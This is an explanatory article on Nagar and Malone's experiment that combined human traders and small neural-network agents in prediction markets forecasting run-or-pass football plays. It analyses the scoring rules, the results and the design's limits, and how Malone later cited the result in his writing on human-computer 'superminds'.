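# Nagar and Malone's experiment on combining human and machine forecasts

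## What did Nagar and Malone want to find out, and how did they test it?

Around 2010, Yiftach Nagar and Thomas W. Malone of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran an experiment to find out whether people and computer programs can forecast better together than either can alone. Malone, a professor of management, directed MIT's Center for Collective Intelligence, where Nagar was his doctoral student. They showed members of the public a recorded game of American football, stopped the video before each play, and let people and small neural-network programs bet on whether the team with the ball would run or pass. Groups that mixed people and programs were the most accurate by most measures.

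Nagar and Malone first reported the work in a 2010 workshop paper, *Combining Human and Machine Intelligence for Making Predictions*, and then in a 2011 paper at an information systems conference, *Making Business Predictions by Combining Human and Machine Intelligence in Prediction Markets*. A third paper, *Improving Predictions with Hybrid Markets*, appeared in 2012 at *Machine Aggregation of Human Judgment*, a symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). Nagar's 2013 master's thesis, which has the same title as the workshop paper, describes the design most fully. All four use the same data, so their agreement is not evidence that the result replicates.

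### Why mix people and programs?

Psychologists have long known that simple statistical rules are hard for experts to beat. Paul Meehl made the case in a 1954 book comparing clinicians' predictions with those of formulas, and he restated it with Robyn Dawes and David Faust in *Science* in 1989. In 2000, William Grove and colleagues pooled 136 studies and found that mechanical methods were about 10 percent more accurate on average. Many of the studies were ties, and experts clearly won in a small minority. Nagar's summary of this research, that models usually beat individual experts and almost never do worse, slightly overstates the models' record.

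A formula always gives the same answer given the same facts, whereas people tire, give too much weight to recent cases, react to the order in which they hear things, and judge probabilities badly. A statistical model fitted to an expert's own past judgments often predicts better than the expert does. Working in groups does not reliably help, because members can persuade one another of the same mistake.

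Nagar and Malone think people still have two advantages over machines. People can take in information that nobody has put into a form a program can use, such as what a video shows. They can also spot what Meehl called a broken-leg case, in which an unusual fact that is obvious to a person makes a normally reliable rule fail. For example, a rule might reliably predict that a certain man will go to the cinema on a given evening, but anyone who hears that he broke his leg that morning will rightly ignore the rule.

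The problem with the broken-leg argument, as Dawes, Faust and Meehl pointed out, is that clinicians who are free to overrule a formula tend to do so too often, and their bad corrections outnumber the good ones. Letting a person edit a program's forecast may therefore not improve it. In a betting market, at least, a trader who wrongly overrules the machines loses money.

The remaining argument for mixing human and machine forecasts comes from research on averaging, and it applies whether the forecasts come from people or models. Suppose two forecasters' errors average zero and have the same variance v, and let r be the correlation between their errors. The average of the two forecasts has an error variance of (v + v + 2rv)/4, which simplifies to v(1 + r)/2. Averaging therefore halves the variance if the errors are uncorrelated (r = 0), reduces it by a quarter if r is 0.5, and leaves it unchanged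 if the forecasters always make the same errors (r = 1).

Adding more forecasters of the same type helps little when their errors are highly correlated. If ten forecasters each have error variance v, and the correlation between any two forecasters' errors is r, the variance of their average is v(1 + 9r)/10. When r is 0.9, that comes to 0.91v, hardly better than one forecaster alone. The experiment's ten programs shared their code and training data, and Nagar later conceded that they were too correlated. Averaging can also make a forecast worse. If one forecaster has an error variance of 1, the other has 4, and their errors are unrelated, the equal-weight average has a variance of 1.25, so anyone who knew which forecaster was better would do better to use that one alone than to weight the two equally.

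Forecasts of football plays are probabilities, and their accuracy is commonly measured with the Brier score, which Nagar and Malone call the mean squared error (MSE). It is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecast that gives a pass 70 percent scores 0.09 if the team passes and 0.49 if it runs. Forecasting 50 percent every time scores 0.25.

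Under this score, an average forecast can never score worse than the mean of its members' scores, because squaring makes one large error count more than two middling ones. If one forecaster gives a pass a 90 percent chance, another gives it 50 percent, and the team passes, their scores are 0.01 and 0.25, with a mean of 0.13. The average forecast, 70 percent, scores 0.09. The average can easily score worse than the best member, as it does here. But if the team passes again on the next play and the two forecasters swap forecasts, each has a mean score of 0.13 over the two plays, and the average forecast beats both with 0.09.

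A combination of forecasts can be more accurate than the best individual forecaster when the forecasters make mistakes on different occasions. The experiment was based on the idea that this might be true of people watching a video and programs using a few coded numbers.

Robert Blattberg and Stephen Hoch had already proposed combining a model with a human judge in a 1990 paper on managers' forecasts, subtitled "50% Model + 50% Manager". They noted that researchers had mostly combined models with models, or experts with experts. Nagar's claimed innovations were combining many people with many models, using neural networks as the models, and combining the forecasts through a market. The workshop paper describes the study as, to its authors' knowledge, the first systematic attempt to use prediction markets in this way.

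Simulation results made the hypothesis look reasonable. In *Simulating prediction markets that include human and automated agents*, a thesis supervised by Malone, Chang (2009) set a tuned version of the project's neural-network trader against simpler programs that stood in for people. One of these programs drew on data from human subjects in the laboratory. Some mixtures of the two types did better than either type alone. But a program standing in for a person cannot notice something on a video, so a proper test of the hypothesis needed real people.

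### How a market produces a probability

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. For example, a contract might pay $1 if the next play is a pass and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks a pass is 70 percent likely values the contract at 70 cents. If it sells for 50 cents, the trader buys, which pushes the price up. Others watching can then read the higher price as a higher probability, as Hibbert (2005) explained in *Zocalo*. Chris Hibbert developed Zocalo, the open-source market software that Nagar and Malone adapted, and also helped with the experiment's software. Nagar and Malone used the closing price, the last price before trading stopped, as the group's forecast.

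Such a market needs someone to take the other side of each bet. In the simplest arrangement, which *Zocalo and Prediction Markets Design* (Hibbert, 2005) also described, one trader offers 60 cents for the PASS contract and another offers 40 cents for the RUN contract. Because the two bids add up to a dollar, the exchange sells each trader the contract they bid on. It breaks even because one of the two contracts must pay $1. But with fewer than twenty traders and only a few minutes to trade, a bid may go unmatched.

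An automated market maker solves this. It is a program that always quotes a price, buys or sells at that price, and adjusts the price after every trade. According to the developer's notes published by CommerceNet, which sponsored Zocalo, the software could run a market maker alongside traders' ordinary standing offers. Nagar and Malone turned the market maker on to keep trading simple and always possible.

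The best-known rule for setting the prices is the economist Robin Hanson's logarithmic market scoring rule (Hanson 2007). Bayesian Investor's 2013 blog post *automated market makers and liquidity* describes Zocalo as combining a logarithmic rule with standing offers. Nagar does not specify which rule the experiment's customised version of Zocalo used, so the following trade illustrates the general method, not the experiment's settings.

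Let x be the number of PASS contracts that traders hold and y the number of RUN contracts. The market maker keeps track of a cost, C = b × ln(e^(x/b) + e^(y/b)), and charges each buyer the amount by which the purchase raises C. The price of one more PASS contract is e^(x/b) / (e^(x/b) + e^(y/b)), which lies between 0 and 1. The larger the constant b is, the more money it takes to move the price.

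If b is 100 and no contracts have been sold, both prices start at 50 cents. A trader who thinks a pass is 70 percent likely buys PASS contracts until the price reaches 70 cents. That takes about 85 contracts and costs about $51, or 60 cents each on average, because the price rises as the trader buys. If the team passes, the contracts pay $85, for a profit of about $34. If the team runs, the trader loses the $51. By the trader's own estimate, the average profit is about $8. The trader stops at 70 cents because another contract would cost more than the trader thinks it is worth, and the market's probability of a pass is now 70 percent. A second trader who thinks a pass is 60 percent likely would buy RUN contracts until the price of PASS fell to 60 cents. The market maker may lose money on these trades, but when prices start even it can lose at most b × ln 2, which is about $69 here.

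The closing price therefore depends on who traded last, how much money each trader had, and how boldly each one used it, so it is not a plain average of what people think. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2004), in *Prediction Markets*, treat the price of a contract like this one as the market's expectation of the probability. Nagar, citing their work, adopted that reading but acknowledged a dispute about how closely a price matches the traders' mean belief. The arithmetic of averaging explains why mixing human and machine forecasts might help, but not what a market will do with the mixture.

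Nagar and Malone chose a market over a simple average of the forecasts mainly because a market's price updates as news comes in and the prospect of profit gives people a reason to pay attention. Someone who has put their knowledge into a program can also let it trade, and step in by hand only when they think they know better than the program. Nagar and Malone granted that a market's advantage in accuracy may be small. They cited *Prediction Without Markets* (2010), in which Goel, Reeves, Watts and colleagues found that elementary forecasting methods did about as well as markets on football, baseball and films.

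Besides the Brier score, Nagar and Malone graded the closing prices with the log score, a penalty equal to minus the base-10 logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. If the closing price put the chance of a pass at 80 percent and the team passed, the penalty is 0.097. If it put the chance at 20 percent and the team passed, the penalty is 0.699. A forecast of 50 percent always gets a penalty of 0.301. The log score penalizes confident mistakes more heavily than the Brier score does. When something forecast at 1 percent happens, the Brier penalty is 0.98 out of a maximum of 1, while the log penalty is 2 and grows without limit as the forecast probability approaches zero.

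Both scores are "proper", meaning that forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Nagar also computed the mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and outcome, which is not proper. Someone who believes an event is 70 percent likely gets the best expected score on that measure by forecasting 100 percent.

### The football experiment

In American football, the team with the ball gets four attempts, or downs, to advance ten yards. Before each one, it chooses whether to run with the ball or throw it, and it tries to hide the choice from the defence. In *Architecture of a Prediction Economy* (2008), Jason Carver, a student of Malone's who built the first version of the platform, wrote that this was interesting because the outcome depends on the intentions of a couple of people who are trying to conceal them, and because each question is settled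 within minutes. Nagar also had more serious problems in mind, such as predicting the moves of business competitors or insurgent groups, where patterns exist but are hard to identify. MIT Lincoln Laboratory and the US Army Research Office funded the work.

The machine traders, or agents, were very small neural networks, which are programs that learn from examples to turn inputs into an output. Computer science students at MIT built them from a free software package, and the team trained them on the plays of one earlier game. For each play, an agent received the down, the number of yards needed for a new set of downs, and whether the previous play had been a run or a pass. It received no information from the video. In the experiment, each agent also used the market price, and it traded only when the forecast's confidence level was high enough.

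Carver's thesis describes an early version of such an agent, which used the distance to the goal line instead of the previous play. The network produced a number between 0 (a run) and 1 (a pass). If the number was close enough to 0 or 1, the agent checked the market maker's price and bought or sold up to a fixed number of PASS contracts to push the price toward a preset level. Otherwise, it did not trade.

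Carver tested the network on 32 plays of a college game, and it predicted 62.5 percent of them correctly. When it had to predict only the plays for which its output was within 0.08 of 0 or 1, it got seven out of eight right. But Carver had picked 0.08 as the best of eight settings tried on those same plays, so this result probably overstates the network's skill.

For the main experiment, Nagar and Malone ran 20 laboratory sessions of about three hours each. They recruited a new group of 15 to 19 people for each session, a total of 351, mostly through web advertisements. The advertisements encouraged football fans to participate and mentioned that knowing the game could raise their earnings, but anyone could take part. Participants received a base payment plus a bonus of up to 75 percent of that amount, in proportion to the money left in their trading account at the end. Balances carried over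 from one market to the next, so early winners had more to bet with later.

Each session began with instructions and practice rounds, followed by 20 plays from a single game. Every session used the same plays, and the researchers excluded any that were neither runs nor passes. The video stopped just before each play began, and a market in RUN and PASS contracts opened for three and a half minutes. The researchers chose that length after observing when trading dried up in pilot sessions. Participants got a warning 30 seconds before the market closed. The video then resumed and showed what the team had done.

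Ten software agents traded alongside the people in half of each session, either the first ten plays or the last ten, chosen at random. The participants knew that agents would trade in some of the markets, but the researchers did not tell them which, and according to Nagar they generally could not tell. People who knew they were trading against machines might have traded differently for that reason alone. The ten agents ran the same code, and the researchers staggered their start times so that each would meet a different price.

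Each session therefore produced ten humans-only markets and ten hybrid markets, with the same people in both. Nagar and Malone also ran ten sessions without people, in which ten agents traded with one another on all 20 plays. This made 200 markets of each kind, 600 in total, with every play appearing ten times in each condition. However, the experiment used only 20 different plays, and the hybrid markets had more traders than the other two kinds.

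## How accurate were the three kinds of market, and what does that show?

The hybrid markets forecast best on every measure except mean absolute error, where they tied with the agents-only markets. The table below gives the figures Nagar reported for the three kinds of market. The last column, calculated from the definitions of the scores, shows how a forecaster would have scored by giving a pass a 60 percent chance on every play, which was the actual share of passes (12 of 20).

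| Measure | Humans-only | Agents-only | Hybrid | Always 60% PASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score (lower is better) | 0.197 | 0.172 | 0.150 | 0.240 |
| Log score (lower is better) | 0.250 | 0.225 | 0.205 | 0.292 |
| Mean absolute error (lower is better) | 0.415 | 0.349 | 0.350 | 0.480 |
| Markets on the correct side of 50% | 139 of 200 | 142 of 200 | 166 of 200 | 120 of 200 |
| Area under the ROC curve (higher is better) | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.50 |

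The gaps in the log score are modest. A forecaster who always gave 62 percent to the outcome that occurred would match the hybrid markets' score. The equivalent figure is 60 percent for the agents-only markets and 56 percent for the humans-only markets.

The gap is wider when measured by the share of correct calls. The hybrid markets ended on the right side of 50 percent in 83 percent of cases, compared with 71 percent for the agents and 69.5 percent for the people. The people correctly anticipated more of the passes than the agents did (77 percent against 66 percent), while the agents anticipated more of the runs (79 percent against 59 percent). The hybrid markets did better than either group on both kinds of play, anticipating 80 percent of passes and 88 percent of runs.

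Nagar gives little weight to the tie on mean absolute error because a defence would prepare in the same way for a 90 percent chance of a pass as for a 95 percent chance, so avoiding large errors matters more than reducing small ones. Another reason to discount this measure is that someone who forecast a pass with certainty on every play would have had a mean absolute error of 0.40, better than the humans-only markets. Their Brier score would also have been 0.40, far worse than if they had forecast 50 percent every time.

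In the workshop paper, Nagar and Malone report that the differences in the log score were statistically significant at the 5 percent level. They did not test the differences in the Brier score for significance, because squared errors do not follow the bell-shaped distribution that their test requires. The thesis also reports significant differences in mean absolute error.

The last row of the table comes from receiver operating characteristic (ROC) analysis, which engineers and doctors use to judge detectors and diagnostic tests. Suppose a coach prepares for a pass whenever the market puts its probability above some cutoff. With a cutoff of 50 percent, the hybrid markets would have alerted the coach to 80 percent of the passes and raised a false alarm on 12.5 percent of the runs. A lower cutoff catches more passes but raises more false alarms. Plotting the two rates against each other for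 every cutoff gives a curve, and the area under it measures how well the forecaster tells passes from runs. An area of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. The area also equals the probability that a randomly chosen pass got a higher PASS price than a randomly chosen run. Nagar cautions that the standard errors for these areas (0.02 to 0.03) may be wrong because the same plays recur, and that there was no accepted test for comparing areas in such cases.

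### Timid people and overconfident programs

The people and the programs made different kinds of errors. Half of the closing prices in the humans-only markets were between 40 and 60 percent, and three quarters were between 30 and 70 percent. About 70 percent of the programs' prices were outside that middle range.

The people's prices were reasonably well calibrated, meaning that passes happened about as often as the prices implied. But calibration alone is not very useful. As *Prediction Without Markets* points out, a forecaster who knows that New York gets about 121 wet days a year can be perfectly calibrated by forecasting a 33 percent chance of rain every day. Those forecasts have no discrimination, because they don't separate wet days from dry ones. The humans-only markets had some of this weakness. Nagar attributes it to risk aversion, though a price near 50 percent could equally come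 from traders who disagreed.

The agents discriminated better but were poorly calibrated. Nagar shows the trade-off by splitting the Brier score into three parts:

Brier score = variability + calibration error − discrimination

Variability depends only on the events. Since 60 percent of the plays were passes, it is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, which is also the score of the constant forecast in the table. A forecaster beats 0.24 by the amount that its discrimination exceeds its calibration error. That margin was 0.043 for the human markets, 0.068 for the agent markets and 0.090 for the hybrid markets. In Nagar's plot of the two components, the hybrid markets discriminated about as well as the agent markets and were almost as well calibrated as the human markets.

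The same pattern appears when the ten prices for each play are averaged. The people were on the wrong side of 50 percent on three plays, but only narrowly, with average errors below 0.58. The agents were on the wrong side on five plays, with errors of 0.60 to 0.85 on four of them. The hybrid markets were on the wrong side only on play 12, when they put the chance of a pass at 46.5 percent and the team passed.

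Averaging over ten markets makes the hybrids look slightly more accurate than they would be in practice, where anyone using such a market would have only one. Individual hybrid markets ended with the wrong prediction 34 times. At most ten of those were on play 12, so at least 24 were on plays where the hybrid markets' average prediction was right.

Nagar and Malone describe the combined forecasts as "more robust" as well as more accurate. They base the claim of robustness largely on the Sharpe ratio, which investors use to compare funds. It divides a fund's average gain over a safe benchmark by the standard deviation of that gain, so of two funds with the same average gain, the steadier one scores higher. Here the benchmark is a forecaster who always gives 50 percent and so always has a Brier score of 0.25. The humans-only markets beat that benchmark by 0.053 on average, the agents by 0.078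 and the hybrids by 0.100. The resulting ratios were 0.41 for the humans, 0.39 for the agents and 0.74 for the hybrids.

Dividing each gain by its ratio gives standard deviations of about 0.13 for the people, 0.20 for the agents and 0.14 for the hybrids. The hybrid markets' accuracy thus varied about as much as the people's, but their gain was nearly twice as large. The ratios based on the log score are almost the same (0.41, 0.37 and 0.72). "Robust" here means that accuracy varied little across these 20 plays, not that the advantage would hold for a different game, sport or program.

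### What the people saw

Play 29 was a pass. On average, the humans-only markets put the chance of a pass at 77 percent, and the agents-only markets put it at 14.5 percent. Before the play, the attacking team lined up in a "shotgun" formation, in which the quarterback stands several yards back to receive the ball. A running back stood beside him. People who know football consider a pass more likely from this lineup, but the agents' three inputs suggested a run. Play 4 was similar. The formation was the same, and the average PASS price was 70 percent in the humans-only markets and 31 percent in the agents-only markets.

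Participants told the researchers in informal interviews that they had used the teams' formations. A few said the commentators had helped, and several mentioned the players' body language. These remarks fit the results but are weak evidence of what caused those results. No group traded without the video, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of what people saw from the effect of what they already knew about football.

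A shotgun formation is also routine, so plays 4 and 29 show people using ordinary information that the programs lacked rather than noticing a broken-leg case. Someone watching the game could have coded the formation as a yes-or-no input, and the agents might then have made fewer of their worst mistakes. Body language would be much harder to code. How much the people added therefore depended partly on how little information the programmers had given the agents.

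On play 29, the prices implied a 77 percent chance of a pass in the human markets and 14.5 percent in the agent markets. An equal average is about 46 percent, on the wrong side of 50, yet the hybrid markets came out above 50 percent on average. This may simply reflect the number of people in them rather than any extra weight given to traders' knowledge. A typical hybrid market had about 17.5 people and ten agents, so people made up 64 percent of the traders, and weighting the two prices by headcount gives a 54 percent chance of a pass.

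On play 12, by contrast, adding the agents made the people's forecast worse. The people were right on their own, the agents were badly wrong, and the hybrid markets were slightly wrong.

### How far twenty plays can carry the result

Nagar acknowledges several limits. The events all had two possible outcomes and came from a single domain. The agents were simple, traded naively and were too alike. Traders who won early had more money to bet, so they had more influence on later prices. As with other laboratory experiments, the results may not hold elsewhere.

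The design has two other weaknesses that Nagar does not list. The first is that the 200 markets of each kind covered only 20 plays from one game. Running each play ten times gives a good estimate of how such groups would price those plays, but much less information about how they would do on others. If the shotgun formation had come up less often in this game, or had more often preceded a run, the people's advantage might have been quite different. Nagar used a statistical model that allowed for the grouping of the data, but does not say whether it treated the plays as a sample from a larger population.

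Much of the hybrids' lead over the agents came from one play. Added up over the 20 plays, the agents' average Brier scores come to 3.44 and the hybrids' to 3.00, a difference of 0.44. On play 29 alone, the agents' average error was 0.855, so their average score was at least the square of that, 0.73. If the ten hybrid prices for that play were all close to 50 percent or better, the hybrids scored about 0.25 or less, and the difference of at least about 0.48 would account for their entire lead. Even if the prices were as widely scattered as possible, play 29 accounts for about half of it.

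The people did well on play 29, so the hybrids' lead over them does not come from that play. Even without play 29, the hybrid markets were right more often than the agents, in at least 156 of 190 cases compared with at most 142.

The second weakness is that some of the hybrid markets' improvement might have come from having more traders of any kind. Averaging more forecasts should have only a small effect. If the correlation between any two people's errors were 0.2, going from 18 people to 28 would cut the error variance of their average by only about 6 percent. In a market, though, extra traders also bring extra money, which can move the price further. Differences in skill among the human traders cannot explain the hybrids' lead over the humans-only markets, because the same people traded in both.

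Nagar calls the result an "existence proof", meaning that it shows at least one situation in which a combination of people and programs outperforms either alone. The data support that claim for these football plays, though the evidence that the combination beat the people is stronger than the evidence that it beat the programs. In a later doctoral thesis, *Essays on collective intelligence*, Nagar, Malone and colleagues (2016) argue that combinations can outperform groups of people or computers on problems where patterns are hard to discern, data are hard to quantify and changes come unexpectedly. Football plays are a reasonable example of such problems, but a single example cannot show how often combinations do better on them.

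### Did the market matter?

The experiment varied who traded but always used a market, so it doesn't show whether the gain depended on the betting or came just from mixing two kinds of forecaster. If mixing was enough, a simple average of their forecasts would have worked as well.

The published scores, though only a partial check, indicate that the hybrid prices were not simply a fixed weighted average of the humans-only and agents-only prices. When an event either happens or does not, the absolute error of an average forecast equals the average of the separate absolute errors, so an equal average of the two prices would have had a mean absolute error of 0.382. The hybrid markets did better, at 0.350. A weighted average could have matched that only by putting about 98 percent of the weight on the agents, and its Brier score would then have been close to the agents' 0.172, much worse than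 the hybrids' 0.150.

One possible reason is that the market gave more weight on each play to whichever traders had better grounds for confidence, as markets are supposed to do. Another is that the hybrid prices were more extreme. Traders who run short of money or confidence stop buying before the price reaches the probability they believe. When people and agents favor the same outcome, combining them in one market can push the price further than either group would have moved it alone. The scores are consistent with both explanations.

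An equally weighted average of the people's and agents' prices might have come close to the hybrid markets' Brier score of 0.150. The Brier score of such an average is lower than the mean of the two separate scores, here 0.185, by a quarter of the mean squared gap between the forecasts. To reach 0.150, the people's and agents' prices would need to differ by about 37 percentage points on a typical play. They differed by 39 points on play 4 and by 62.5 on play 29. Because people's prices were often near 50 percent and agents' prices were often near the extremes, a typical gap of 37 points is large but possible.

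*Prediction Without Markets* gives reason to doubt that betting itself adds much, even in a market with far more money and experience behind its prices than a laboratory market of 18 people. Goel and colleagues compared the Las Vegas betting market on professional football with a statistical model that used only the usual home-team advantage and the two teams' recent win records. The model's forecasts of the final points difference were only 3 percent less accurate than the market's, and the average forecast from an online contest for football fans was only 1 percent less accurate. Even people paid three cents a forecast, with no reward for being right, came close to the market in predicting winners when the researchers counted only the forecasts that people said they were confident about.

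This weakens the case for using markets more than the case for combining human and machine forecasts. If simple averages do nearly as well as markets, someone could average the two kinds of forecast and keep most of the benefit without the expense of running a market.

Later comparisons do not consistently favour markets. Atanasov et al. (2017), in *Distilling the wisdom of crowds*, randomly assigned more than 2,400 people either to trade in prediction markets or to state probabilities directly, on 261 geopolitical events. The market prices were more accurate than a simple average of the stated probabilities. However, according to Penn Today's *Penn Scientists Show Prediction Polls Can Outdo Prediction Markets*, an account of the same research, the most accurate forecasts came from teams whose stated probabilities the researchers combined with an algorithm that gave more weight to people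 with better track records. A market does something similar when successful traders accumulate money, as they did in the football experiment, but 20 plays leave little time to distinguish skill from luck.

Markets can also fail to improve on good models. *Prediction Markets Underperform Simple Baselines For Infectious Disease Forecasting* (Dudley and Magdaleno, 2026) compared public betting markets with standard forecasts of influenza and measles. For influenza, the best combination of the markets and an established ensemble of models gave the markets no weight. For measles, simple statistical baselines beat the markets. The paper attributes the markets' poor performance partly to low trading volume and to bets on impossible outcomes, such as a fall in a cumulative count. Either these traders had no equivalent of a clear view of the formation before the play, or the prices did not reflect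 it.

Nagar accepts that a market will usually cost more to run than a simple average. The case for using one anyway rests on benefits other than accuracy. Nagar argues that, besides providing incentives and constant updating, a market makes forecasting enjoyable and gives people a sense of taking part, which makes them more willing to accept the result. The experiment did not measure these benefits, but they could matter in a company that wants its staff to keep forecasting for years.

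## How did the result enter Malone's argument about superminds?

Malone has used the football result to support a larger idea, that groups of people and computers could become more intelligent than anything that exists now. In *Collective Intelligence*, an interview for the website Edge, Malone (2012) said the core research question of the MIT Center for Collective Intelligence is how to connect people and computers so that together they act more intelligently than any person, group or computer has before.

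In the same interview, Malone recalled that as a second-year student in the early 1970s, he read an article about artificial intelligence by Marvin Minsky, one of the field's founders. The article made the field sound so fast-moving that Malone worried there would be nothing left to solve by graduation. Forty years later, many of the problems were still open. Malone proposed treating it as "not cheating" to have people solve part of a problem, which would make it possible to build an intelligent system without waiting for computers to do everything.

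The football experiment is a small example, since people watched the video and the programs could not. But it meets a much lower standard than the one in the Center's question. The hybrid markets beat groups of 15 to 19 members of the public and ten copies of a small neural network. Nobody compared them with a professional coach or with the best statistical model anyone could have built.

### Prediction economies

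The market in the experiment was part of a more ambitious plan. On an undated MIT project page, Malone and five co-investigators proposed "prediction economies", networks of people and computers that earn money or points for accurate forecasts. These would include prediction markets, markets in other relevant information, and markets in services, such as a person's analysis of an image or a program's statistical analysis. People and their programs could take part in any of them. For example, if prices in two related markets were inconsistent, a program could trade in both until the prices were consistent.

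The plan relies on an argument about incentives. People who can turn their expertise into a program have a reason to do so, because the program can earn money for them. They have a reason to trade by hand only when they can do better than the existing programs.

The incentives matter to Malone's larger argument because they offer a way to divide work between people and machines without anyone managing the division. A manager who combines a model with staff judgment has to decide when staff may overrule the model, and reconsider whenever the model improves. In a prediction economy, the traders would make those decisions themselves, and the division of labour would shift as the programs improved.

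The weak point is that traders act on what they believe about their own skill. In the earlier example, with the market maker's b set at 100, suppose PASS is correctly priced at 70 cents. A trader who wrongly believes that a pass is 90 percent likely will buy about 135 contracts at an average of 81 cents each, and lose about $15 on average. The trader may hold back after losing money, but the trade will already have made the market's forecast worse. Some people will also trade because they enjoy it, and Nagar counts that enjoyment among the benefits of markets.

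Carver, who credits Malone with the idea of a prediction economy, intended traders to build their own agents and made the technical requirements as light as possible so that more of them would. Carver also expected competition to improve the programs. An agent that kept losing would run out of money and drop out, and its owner would have little reason to put it back. Successful agents would have more money to move prices with. Carver quotes Robin Hanson's line that "the sheep bring out the wolves" to explain why even bad agents might be useful, since their mistakes give better-informed traders a reason to join in.

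The football experiment tested almost none of this. Participants could trade only by hand, and MIT students had built the agents for them. Competition could not select the better programs either, because all ten ran the same code. The experiment does bear on one step of the argument, that people trading by hand can add information the programs lack.

A working prediction economy might have made that human contribution smaller, because participants who understood the shotgun formation could have profited by writing agents that accounted for it. The experiment measured the value of combining people and programs before anyone had tried to build the people's knowledge into the programs.

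### The result on stage

In October 2013, Malone spoke at an IBM research colloquium on "cognitive systems", IBM's term for computers that learn and work with people. Irving Wladawsky-Berger, who attended, wrote on a blog that Malone discussed the football experiment and a set of studies published in *Science* in 2010, in which small groups worked on a range of tasks. Groups that did well on one task tended to do well on others, and their success depended only moderately on their members' individual intelligence.

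Wladawsky-Berger's summary gets the order of the results right but makes the machines sound more impressive than they were. It describes "different computer-based statistical models" that use sophisticated analysis and "have no biases", but the agents were copies of one small, overconfident network. The wording may be Wladawsky-Berger's rather than Malone's, but it shows how easily the experiment can be mistaken for a test of advanced AI.

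The talk reminded Wladawsky-Berger of a comparison in *The Signal and the Noise*, Nate Silver's book about forecasting. Baseball scouts' predictions about players were about 15 percent better than predictions from statistics alone, apparently because good scouts used the statistics along with what they learned by watching and meeting the players. As in the football result, people supplied information missing from the numbers, but the scouts combined the two kinds of evidence themselves rather than through a market.

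Malone ended the talk by suggesting that all the world's people and computers might one day form a single global brain, and that human survival may depend on combining human and machine intelligence to make choices that are wise as well as smart. Malone offered this as a personal observation, and had said much the same to Edge a year earlier. The experiment has no bearing on this idea, because wisdom in this sense involves choosing good goals, and the traders only had to predict what a team would do in twenty football plays.

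The result also appears in two later sets of slides by Malone, *Superminds* (2018) and *Human-Computer Collaboration* (2019). Both include the same bar chart, with the statement "Humans and computers combined are more accurate than either alone." The bars show the Brier score and the log score for people, computers and the two combined, and the scale starts at zero, so the chart does not exaggerate the differences. A note describes all differences as statistically significant, and an asterisk links it to the log score. That matches the tests in the workshop paper, but an audience could easily think the note covers both scores.

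The chart omits the tie on mean absolute error, which is easy to defend given that measure's flaws. More importantly, it doesn't show that the data come from 20 plays in a single game, though Malone may well have explained this aloud. Still, the slide's statement is about humans and computers in general, whereas in the 2011 paper cited on the slide, Nagar and Malone reported their findings in the past tense and suggested only that the approach "may be especially useful" in certain situations. Malone later co-wrote a meta-analysis that found, on average, the opposite of the slide's statement.

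### Computers in the group

In May 2018 Malone published *Superminds*. He defines a supermind as a group of individuals acting together in ways that seem intelligent, which is broad enough to cover a company, a market or a country. He chose "seem" because whether a group looks intelligent depends on which goals an observer thinks it has.

Malone set out the argument in *How Human-Computer ‘Superminds’ Are Redefining the Future of Work*, published the same month in MIT Sloan Management Review. He observes that groups of people already do most things, and recommends putting "computers in the group" wherever they are useful. Many people instead assume that computers will eventually do most things alone, with "humans in the loop" where machines still need help. In Malone's account, a computer can join a group as a tool, an assistant, a peer or even a manager. The football agents were peers in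 this sense, because they traded on the same terms as the human participants, who generally could not tell that agents were present.

Malone argued for keeping people in these groups mainly because computers had only specialized intelligence, with each program able to do a narrow range of things. In 2018 Malone wrote that no computer came close to the general intelligence of a normal five-year-old, or could converse sensibly about as many topics. Malone expected general AI to take "quite a few decades" more, and until then people would have to supply the general intelligence. The point about conversation soon became outdated, as chatbots can now discuss far more subjects than a child can.

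The football result does not depend on that premise, because combining forecasts can help whenever people and machines make different mistakes, no matter how broad the machines' abilities are. But the benefit shrinks if the machines gain access to everything the people know.

In the 2019 slides, Malone distinguishes five ways superminds make decisions. Hierarchies delegate decisions to particular individuals, and democracies vote. In markets, the overall decision is the sum of the agreements between individual buyers and sellers. Communities reach an informal consensus based on shared norms and reputations. In ecosystems, whoever is strongest prevails.

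The experiment tested only a market, and the same people and programs might not have done as well under another arrangement. If 18 people and ten identical agents had voted on each play, the agents would all have voted the same way and needed only five people to join them to outvote the other 13. In a hierarchy, a manager might have looked at the agents' forecast and then decided whether to overrule it, which worked badly for the clinicians whom Dawes, Faust and Meehl discussed.

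### A machine for planning strategy

Malone's most detailed business example is a "cyber-human strategy machine", a system in which many people and programs would develop a company's strategic plan. In the article, he imagines how it might work at Procter & Gamble (P&G), the maker of Pantene shampoo and Tide detergent, but says he had no reason to think the company was doing this.

Employees would first propose strategies in linked online contests, some for single brands and others for combining the brands' plans into a strategy for the whole company. Experts would then judge whether the proposals were feasible and what they would cost, and prediction markets might estimate demand. A contract might pay $1 if Pantene's annual sales were between $1.8 billion and $1.9 billion. Data analysis would track customers and competitors, and software would suggest strategies that had worked elsewhere.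 Programs would also learn to imitate the experts' evaluations and gradually take over the routine ones. The company's managers would choose the final strategy from a short list.

Prediction markets help with the deciding stage of this plan, but the article does not mention the football experiment. Malone supports using these markets by citing ones that have predicted box-office receipts and presidential elections, and he describes them at this stage as a way to combine many people's opinions. The slides connect the experiment to the strategy machine by presenting the football result as evidence about prediction markets and then including those markets in the machine.

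Malone drew three lessons from the strategy machine in a 2019 book chapter, *How can human-computer “superminds” develop business strategies?* The first is that the combined intelligence of people and computers matters more than the intelligence of the computers alone. The second is that computers may often contribute most through "hyperconnectivity", or connecting people in new ways. The third is that the most important uses of computers will probably be those in which people and computers do things better together than either could alone.

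The experiment gives some support to the first and third lessons, because a combination performed best on its one task. It provides no evidence about hyperconnectivity, because each session had fewer than 20 people and the researchers did not vary how participants were connected. Malone relies there on examples such as Wikipedia and the volunteers who developed the Linux operating system. These examples show that large online groups can produce valuable work, but they are not experiments that compare people, computers and combinations on the same task.

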